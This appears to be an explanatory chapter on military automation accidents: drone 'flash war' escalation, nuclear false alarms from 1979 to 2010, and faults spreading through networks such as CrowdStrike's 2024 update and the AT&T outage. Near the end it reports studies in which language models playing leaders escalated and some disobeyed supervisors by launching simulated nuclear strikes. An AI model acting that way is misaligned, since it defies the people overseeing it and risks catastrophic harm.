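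### When two sides' weapons react to each other

Automated systems can also make an error worse by responding to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Regulators concluded that one automated program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and that other firms' high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Some researchers dispute this explanation, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse, and warns that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war" in a similar way.

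Suppose two hostile countries have armed drones patrolling the same strait, with orders to fire back if attacked. Because of a defect, one drone mistakes a flash of sunlight on the water for a missile launch and fires. The other country's drones detect a real missile and correctly fire back. The first country's remaining drones are now under real attack, so they also fire back, as specified. Correcting the defect would no longer end the fight, because only the first shot was a software failure.

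Whether the fight grows depends on how many return shots each shot provokes. If the average is 0.8, a fight that starts with one shot ends after about five. If the average is 1.5, the tenth reply consists of about 58 shots, bringing the total from both sides to about 170. With ten seconds between replies, the fight reaches that point in less than two minutes.

One cautious side may be enough to keep an exchange of fire between drones from escalating. If one country's drones fire three shots for every shot they receive, and the other's fire one for every four, the average number of shots falls by a quarter with each full exchange (3 × 0.25 = 0.75). But the cautious country takes more hits in the meantime, and it can't calculate the result in advance because its enemy keeps its firing rules secret. The two sides also can't test their systems together.

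Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. They halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre notes that war has no outside authority that can stop both sides at once. Each country would have to order its own weapons to cease fire while the other's were still shooting.

Armed forces may be most tempted to use autonomous drones during a crisis, when a mistaken shot would also be most dangerous. Scharre thinks they might send drones on patrol because drones put no crew at risk, react quickly and can defend themselves if an enemy jams their communications. Even without a defect, such a drone could start a war by attacking a legitimate target that its commanders did not yet want to attack.

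No war is known to have started this way, so the argument that a flash war could happen depends on the comparison with markets and on reasoning about how such systems would behave. The 2003 incident in which an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery is a small example of one side reacting to another's automated system. It ended because the battery did not shoot back. In past nuclear false alarms, officers had at least a few minutes to doubt their computers, but two fleets of drones might leave them only seconds.

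### Could such an accident kill a million people?

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years. An accident in which drones killed 5,000 of their own side's soldiers would fall far below this threshold, though it could decide a war.

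Shah and colleagues doubt that a mistake alone would cause harm on this scale. They argue that where people expect deliberate attacks, the defences against attackers should also stop accidents, and that in other settings ordinary safety engineering greatly reduces the risk. They are less confident about military uses, because the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the dangers.

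The argument about defences is also weaker for weapons, because engineers design them to get through an enemy's protection, and a country's own drones may be inside its defences when they fail. Scharre also worries that armed forces may regard autonomous weapons as safe because they are precise, whereas everyone knows that nuclear weapons need special care.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe several dozen ways AI could end civilisation. One is a large autonomous army that attacks people because of a command error. They don't explain how the error would arise or estimate its probability. They think small killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe on their own.

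The error could be simple. An ordinary autonomous weapon would check whether a person is an enemy before attacking. If a defect made this check always return "yes," the weapon would follow the three-step program that Turchin gives in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*: find a human, kill the human, repeat. Turchin argues that once an army of robots exists, destroying humanity no longer requires a highly intelligent AI, because the weapons can already search and attack.

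Turchin also sets out what would have to be true before drones could threaten humanity:

- They would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with larger drones carrying them most of the way.
- They would have to get through defences such as nets, lasers and guns.
- Countries would have to build enormous numbers of them, and then use them against civilians through war, a cyberattack or a command error.
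- Superintelligent AI would have to arrive late enough for such fleets to exist first.

In 2018 a small drone with a camera and about ten minutes of battery life cost about $30. One for each of ten billion people would have cost $300 billion, excluding weapons and delivery. Turchin puts the chance of human extinction through such a chain of events, including an accidental order to attack everyone, at about 1 percent. This is a personal judgement, and Turchin gives no calculation or time period for it.

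Maas and colleagues examine the practical barriers to killing a million people. Cost is not much of an obstacle. They cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate that an attack with $100 drones could cause 100,000 casualties for $40 million, assuming that half the drones succeed and that delivery doubles the price. At the same rate, a million casualties would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

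Maas and colleagues considered supply a more serious limit. In 2019, the defence information company Janes forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, although consumers were already buying about five million civilian drones a year. The researchers concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, but acknowledged that determined states could greatly increase production.

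The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast obsolete. Russia and Ukraine now build small attack drones by the million, so the number of drones is a much weaker barrier to mass harm in 2026 than it seemed in 2019.

Autonomy is harder to measure. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack targets without a human operator, and they say the number has grown substantially. They also mention drones in Ukraine that could in principle operate fully autonomously, though outsiders could not tell whether anyone had used them that way. Many of the war's small drones have relied on a pilot to choose the target, which makes them semi-autonomous even if a computer steers the last part of the flight. But a software update could let a large number of piloted drones choose targets themselves, so a count of autonomous weapons could be wrong within a month.

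Most of this research concerns deliberate attacks, and the barriers to an accident are different. An attacker who wanted to kill a million people would bring the drones to crowded cities and launch them together. In an accident, the drones would be wherever the armed forces had put them, often in storage or near a front line, and most would have too little range to reach a distant city. However, an accident needs no motive. Governments have little reason to build a drone fleet for mass killing when they already have nuclear weapons, but a fleet built for an ordinary war could still fail.

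Suppose 10,000 autonomous drones are flying near populated areas when a shared defect makes them attack civilians. If each drone carries one warhead and half the warheads kill one person each, 5,000 people die. If each drone carries four warheads with the same success rate, 20,000 die. Killing a million people would take 50 times as many four-warhead drones, or weapons that kill many people with each attack.

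Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Maas and colleagues, argues that drone swarms could kill as many people as the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people respectively. But even a very large accident would be more likely to cause a million deaths by starting a war than through the drones' own attacks. A government that had just lost 20,000 citizens to a neighbour's drones would have to decide within hours, or less, whether to believe that a software error was the cause.

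## Could a computer fault start a nuclear war?

When a computer warns of a nuclear attack, a government may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. In the known false alarms, no computer could have launched a missile by itself, but a fault could have convinced the people who control the missiles that an attack was coming. If they had launched, finding the error minutes later would not have helped, because nobody can recall a missile in flight.

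### From the satellite to the president

In 1980, two US senators investigated a series of false alarms in the American missile warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a detailed public description of that system. According to the report, satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket motors, and radars would detect the missiles themselves some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other.

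Most of the data went to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. Two belonged to the Pentagon, and the third was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also reported directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with the original data.

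If something looked suspicious, the posts held a conference call, and they brought in more senior people if the threat seemed real.

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
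| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls usually concerned harmless heat sources or sensor adjustments. Making the sensors less sensitive would have reduced the calls but made a real launch easier to miss.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less. In the late 1970s the United States added "launch under attack" to its war plan, an option to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. Detection, the conferences, the president's decision and the launch all had to happen within the warheads' flight time. Robert Gates, a White House aide in those years and later defence secretary, estimated in his memoir that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*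 (2012), a collection of declassified records, quotes the memoir.

On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon phoned William Odom, a military adviser at the White House, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That autumn he argued against launching missiles in response to electronic warnings. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

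Supporters of the option say that an enemy might otherwise hope to destroy the land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Wright (2015) answered in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that even if all 450 were destroyed, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles, which should deter any attacker. This argument is strong as long as the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders.

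Soviet planners rejected launch on warning and expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In peacetime, the Soviet launch network could not physically carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that switched the network on, but would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

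Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to "reliable data" of a missile launch. A 2024 revision added large launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the underlying procedure has probably changed little and that the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

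On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The missiles came from a simulation that engineers used to test the computers, and it had somehow reached the live warning display. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in an explanation forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while the radars detected none. The satellites were also working normally and detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradictions within a minute, and the threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

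By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off without him. Brown reported that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's timing also conflicts with a headline in a later National Security Archive posting. According to the headline, eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown was responsible for the system, so he had a reason to give the more reassuring version.

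The failure involved false data and a poor procedure, but nobody has established exactly how the simulation got through. Newspapers blamed a technician who loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD officials already knew the hazard of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate test computer, but they were refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

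### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own screens showed nothing. Over the next few minutes, SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display also began to show attacks. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) reports that the Pentagon's display listed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

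NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in a communications computer began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Changing a zero to a two takes only one wrong binary digit. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, and nobody there could see what the other posts were receiving.

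The original fault was in the hardware, but it produced an attack warning because of how the message was designed. GAO also blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, but apparently nothing in it stopped a message reporting missiles that no sensor had detected.

As a first repair, engineers installed a software trap to catch the error. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as before to find the source. On 6 June the twos appeared again, the trap failed to catch them, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

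Later changes removed the missile counts from the test message and gave NORAD a display of everything it sent out. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the results match. The check catches damage that occurs after the first calculation. If a chip corrupts the message earlier, the number will match the corrupted version, so NORAD added programs to trace each message through its preparation.

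The sensors detected no attack on either day, which exposed the error, and the shifting, illogical numbers made it more obvious. But people added some confusion. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD timeline, records that the US Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles during the first alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, calling the conference prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

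Gates gives a more frightening account of one of these alarms. Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is consistent with the June fault because it contains only twos and zeros, but the figure of 250 doesn't fit that pattern.

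### September 1983: five missiles from Montana

The Soviet false alarm came from the satellite system itself, called Oko. *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, says that the Soviet Union put Oko into service in late 1982 although it wasn't fully ready. On 26 September 1983 its computers reported a missile launch from a US base in Montana, followed by four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had spent much of his career working on Oko's software.

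The usual explanation is that the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, which resembled the flame of a rocket. If so, the sensor recorded real light, and the fault lay in the program's rule for recognising a launch. In the terms used for the ship-defence program, this was probably a wrong specification, because its writers had not allowed for that combination of sun, cloud and satellite.

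Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launches and then reported a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his main reason as the number of missiles, which was only five when he expected a real attack to use far more. That expectation was an assumption about American strategy and could have been wrong. He also distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars were the only independent sensors, and they could not confirm his judgement until several minutes later, when they showed nothing.

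Podvig's account of Soviet procedure casts doubt on the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In his account, the alarm still had to pass through higher command centres, and even a preliminary command would not have launched anything. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that the autumn of 1983 was unusually tense. A Soviet preliminary command might have alarmed the United States if US intelligence had detected it.

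### October 2010: fifty missiles out of contact

A fault can also cut commanders off from their missiles. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for up to an hour. A computer in one underground control centre had begun sending signals out of turn, which disrupted the other centres' communication with the missiles. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly fitted circuit card, a hardware fault possibly caused by poor maintenance.

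The crews noticed the problem because the missiles' status reports showed errors, and they restored contact after taking the faulty centre off the network. The stray signals could not have launched a missile, because a launch requires a coded command. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. In a crisis, though, commanders who suddenly lost contact with 50 missiles might have suspected sabotage or the start of an attack.

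### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because people had been able to override the computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980 and denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. But GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements may be right, since an alarm can damage relations with another nuclear power without leading to a launch. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

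Good evidence supports the optimistic reading. In the two American cases, the fault occurred after the sensors had collected their data, so officers could expose it by checking the sensors. If satellites and radars each produced ten convincing false alarms a year at random times, each lasting ten minutes, a satellite alarm would overlap with a radar alarm only about once in 260 years.

That figure depends on the errors being independent. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, Scott Sagan notes that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm. Such a test had taken place less than three months before the June alarms. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the twos had appeared that night,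 the sensors would have shown a real missile as well. Sagan treats the alarms as normal accidents and sees officials' faith in the safeguards as part of the problem.

In 1985 GAO found that false events at NORAD had continued after the repairs, although Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, wrote that later failures did not trigger alert measures. This suggests that the new procedures were better at limiting the effects of errors, even if they did not prevent them.

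There have been too few serious cases to settle the argument. If each threat assessment conference had a 50 percent chance of ending in a mistaken launch, four in a row would still end safely about 6 percent of the time. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but the four conferences of 1979 and 1980 alone can't rule it out. A longer record helps more, so the next table covers the roughly 60 years that missiles have been on alert, assuming a constant annual chance of accidental nuclear war.

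| Annual chance | Chance of 60 years without an accidental war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 99 percent |

The peaceful record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 percent or more, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, even though the two imply very different risks over a century.

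In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a model to estimate the yearly chance that a false alarm would lead to nuclear war between the US and Russia. They combined the rate of false alarms, the chance of a US–Russian crisis and the chance that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. Records of past conferences called to evaluate alarms help in estimating the false alarm rate. The chance of a launch is largely guesswork, because there is no record of a president or Soviet leader deciding whether to launch during such an alarm. Their estimates ranged from a small fraction of 1 percent a year to several percent.

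In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated that crises like the one over Cuba in 1962 create a 0.02 to 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war each year. He multiplied the expected frequency of such crises by the chance that one would lead to nuclear war. His figure includes deliberate escalation and leaves out false alarms in calmer times, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from computer faults.

### Promises of human control, and new software

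In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

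The Soviet Union considered automatic retaliation. It built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss letting it act without human involvement, but the documents also show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way.

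A promise of human control would not have prevented any of the false alarms, because people were in control throughout but received faulty information. The American wording does cover actions that inform the president, but it doesn't specify how much of the analysis a computer may do.

Governments publish little about the software in their current warning systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan for a joint command network in which AI would organise and analyse incoming data. The plan includes integrating nuclear command and communications into the network. This would put nuclear commanders on the same network as AI tools built for other purposes, though the plan doesn't show that a learned model already assesses missile warnings.

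Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI in nuclear command could make false alarms more likely, but does not estimate by how much. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons a more likely source of global catastrophe than autonomous weapons, and outline six hypothetical ways it could lead to escalation.

The 1980 alarm suggests one way a learned model could increase the danger. Officers dismissed it because the numbers made no sense and the sensors had detected no attack. If a model combined all the sensor data into a single estimate, such as a 90 percent chance of attack, an error could look plausible and officers would have less to compare it with. They would also find it hard to check the model's reasoning, a concern that *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises.

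Using AI to advise on how to respond carries a separate risk. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Both experiments used models that are now outdated, and neither tested a real warning system. They are better evidence against letting such models recommend a response than against using AI to check sensor data.

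AI could also help expose a false alarm, for example by flagging that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without any explosion. Engineers could limit a model to flagging reasons to doubt a warning, so that it could never issue one. But it might then cast doubt on a warning of a real attack. Brown had a similar worry in June 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real attack.

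## How do networks spread a failure, and what does isolation prevent?

In June 1980, a faulty chip in one NORAD computer in Colorado sent false missile warnings over communication lines to command posts hundreds of miles away. A fault can spread through a network without an attacker. It can travel as bad data that other computers accept, as a software update, as a message that makes the next machine fail, or through a link or a burst of traffic that nobody planned. Network isolation means keeping a system off other networks, or limiting what can pass between them. How much it helps depends on which route the fault takes.

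### Bad data on the Yorktown

In September 1997 the US cruiser Yorktown lost engine power during manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia. The Navy was using the ship to test commercial computers that would let a smaller crew run it. These computers controlled the ship's machinery over a shared local network.

Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) quotes a memo by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships. Someone had entered a zero in a data field, and the computers could not divide by it. The database overflowed and crashed the consoles and control terminals across the network. The ship had no propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes. Fleet officials denied a civilian engineer's claim that the failure lasted longer, and also denied that the ship had to be towed to port.

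A petty officer entered the zero while calibrating a fuel valve, according to Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), in which officials blamed human error rather than the Windows NT operating system. Human error is only part of the explanation, because people often mistype numbers and a program should check that a typed number isn't zero before dividing by it. The Canadian company CAE, which designed the control system, said a newer version would probably have prevented the failure, according to Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). CAE had a product to defend, but its claim is plausible because the missing check is simple.

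In *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*, Walsh describes how the slip set off a cascade of failures through the ship's electronic controls. Spare consoles didn't help because they depended on the same network and database. On a ship with separate controls, the same slip might have disabled only one valve.

### Updates to GPS and to office computers

On 11 January 2010 the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control the GPS satellites. Some military receivers soon had trouble locking on to the signals, although nobody had changed the receivers themselves. SpaceNews reported that more than 8,000 were affected. They all contained a security module that checks whether a signal is genuine, and this module had trouble authenticating messages in a new format. At least 86 US weapon systems used receivers of that type.

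The problem interrupted one programme still in development but disabled no weapon already in service. In an Associated Press story carried by the Honolulu Advertiser, officials said that 8,000 to 10,000 receivers, about 1 percent of the military's total, "could have been affected". The Air Force first blamed defective software in the receivers, then called it a compatibility problem. It admitted that it had not tested these receivers with the new ground software beforehand.

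The Air Force and the manufacturer, Trimble, found the cause in less than two weeks and began installing a temporary fix, according to HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January*. That was quick for peacetime but would be very slow during a war. The episode also shows that someone else's update can affect a weapon whose GPS receiver has no network cable or radio transmitter, because the receiver's antenna still picks up new message formats from satellites.

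A much larger failure hit civilian computers on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches for signs of attack. The update crashed computers in airports, hospitals and offices around the world. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, which Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, put at under 1 percent of all Windows machines.

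The defect was similar to the one in the invented ship's 256-place table. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection feature, released that February, was defined with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months, because every detection rule that used the feature accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, accessed memory outside the list, and crashed.

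Several checks had missed the mismatch. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st field. A separate program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available, so it approved the faulty rule.

The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That works out at more than 100,000 computers a minute. Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

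CrowdStrike already had a system for releasing software gradually. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes how new versions of the main program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. But none of this applied to the detection rules CrowdStrike sent to customers, which it classed as configuration data rather than code.

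Armed forces could easily make the same distinction. A weapon's main program may change once a year after long tests, while its maps, target lists and descriptions of enemy radars change every week. A new entry in one of those files can trigger an old defect in the program, just as the 21st field did.

### How one telephone switch disabled the next

The outage in the US telephone system in January 1990 spread through ordinary messages. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduced the company's technical account. Long-distance calls passed through 114 large switches, and at about 2:30 in the afternoon on 15 January one in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, which was routine. The trouble began when it started working again:

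- The New York switch resumed sending call messages to its neighbours. On receiving the first one, a processor in each neighbouring switch began updating its record to show that New York was back.
- A defect left that processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two more call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and it shut down to restart.
- A duplicate processor took over, but it ran the same software. Another close pair of messages shut it down too, which cut the whole switch off from the signalling network.
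- The same thing then happened to processors in other switches, and the failures kept recurring.

AT&T had put the defect into every switch in a mid-December update meant to let the switches reach a backup signalling network faster if the main one failed. The company had tested the update rigorously in the laboratory.

A laboratory could miss such a defect if it tested with light traffic. Suppose the vulnerable period lasts three seconds and messages arrive at random. At one message a second, the chance that two arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other is about 3 percent, so the test would usually pass. At ten messages a second, the chance is about 95 percent, because ten times the traffic produces a hundred times as many close pairs.

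The calculation also fits the way the outage ended. Standard repair procedures failed, so engineers suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, and fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. The last part of the network recovered at 11:30 that night, after nine hours. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reports AT&T's estimate that about half the long-distance, international and toll-free calls dialled on its network had failed.

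Drones in a swarm constantly exchange messages about their position and condition, so a defect could let one drone's routine restart disable its neighbours, whose restarts would then disable others. The failure would spread if each restart caused more than one further restart on average, and die out if it caused fewer.

### Two nuclear plants

Engineers sometimes don't know that two systems are connected, or how one can affect the other. In March 2008 a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically for 48 hours after an engineer updated software on a computer in the plant's business network. The Washington Post explained the cause that June, based on the plant's report to the regulator. The business computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the new software was meant to keep the data on the two machines identical. When the business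 computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The plant's safety systems responded to the missing values as they would to a drop in the reactor's cooling water, and shut the reactor down.

Technicians at Hatch knew that data could pass between the two networks in both directions, but the engineer did not know that restarting an office computer would reset a control computer. The plant later removed the physical connections between the affected machines.

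On 19 August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down a reactor by hand after the controllers for both of the pumps that circulate water through it stopped responding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) attributes the failure to excessive traffic on the plant's control network. Tests at the plant confirmed that too much traffic made the controllers stop responding.

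On a basic network of this type, every device receives broadcast messages and must spend time on each one, even if it is meant for another device. The network at Browns Ferry could carry ten megabits a second, enough for almost 15,000 of the shortest messages each second. At that rate, a small controller that takes a tenth of a millisecond to examine each message would need almost 1.5 seconds to examine one second's messages, leaving no time to run a pump.

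Nobody established where the traffic came from. A controller in the plant's water-purification system failed at the same moment. It might have flooded the network, but its manufacturer thought the excess traffic had more likely made it fail too. The plant's safety systems worked as designed, and the NRC noted that only equipment without a safety role had frozen, but losing the pumps had still put the reactor into a potentially unstable condition at high power.

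### A drone boat under tow

A US Navy accident in 2025 began with a valid message sent by mistake. On 23 June, in the Channel Islands Harbor in California, a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea for a test when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical treatment. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident and quoted a Navy spokesperson, who said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

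Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The vessel was a GARC, a 16-foot drone boat running control software from the defence contractor L3Harris. A safety lock was supposed to keep it from switching to autonomous mode until it was far out at sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock.

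In autonomous mode, the software had to keep the drone at least 80 metres from every other object. That rule is sensible on the open sea, but the drone was tied to a towboat. In an incident that lasted about three minutes, the drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side, capsized the towboat, and then turned back towards it. Another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water while a third boat rescued him.

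Manson's account doesn't explain what switched on autonomous mode, because releasing a lock should only permit that mode, not start it. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story published by Dawn, may explain part of this. In it, a person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software. The same source gave that explanation for a second accident a few weeks later, in which a drone boat ran into another that had stalled during a software problem. L3Harris defended its software and told Manson that the operator on the dock did not work for the company.

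According to Manson, engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made each boat display its mode prominently. A message sent from a distance could release the original interlock (a device or check that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold), but it cannot press a physical button.

The GARC had no live ammunition aboard in June 2025. In July 2026 the Navy confirmed that the type had taken part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). A mistaken message that releases a lock would be far more dangerous on an armed boat.

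### What each kind of isolation blocks

Engineers can limit how far a fault spreads in several ways, but each would have helped in only some of the accidents above.

| Form of isolation | How it works | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No data link to any outside network | Data, messages and traffic from outside | Faults that start inside, and anything people carry in |
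| One-way link | Hardware that can send but not receive, or the reverse | Anything travelling in the forbidden direction | Bad data in the permitted direction |
| Separate segments | Filters between parts of a network limit which messages pass and how many | Floods of traffic, and messages the other part doesn't need | Permitted messages with wrong contents |
| Partitions in one computer | Each program has its own memory and a fixed share of processor time | Crashes and runaway programs | Wrong results that one program passes to another |
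| Staged updates | A few units receive an update before the rest | Updates that fail soon after installation | Updates whose defect shows itself later |

An air gap is the strictest form of isolation, and it would have prevented the shutdown at Hatch by leaving no path from the office computer to the control system. It would not have helped at Browns Ferry, where the traffic that froze the pumps came from inside a control network that was already effectively air-gapped. The NRC (2007) ruled out a cyberattack there on the grounds that the control network was physically and electrically independent of the networks that connect to the outside.

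A one-way link carries data without opening a path back. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. Since the detector can't emit light, no software error can make data flow backwards. Hatch could have used such a link to send readings to its business network, and a restart in the office would then have had no effect on the reactor. However, the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived.

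Whether a one-way link protects a weapon depends on which way the data flows. A drone that only sends maintenance data out is safe from faults on the maintenance network, but a link that only brings target lists in will still deliver a wrong list. A GPS receiver has the same weakness because it also only brings data in.

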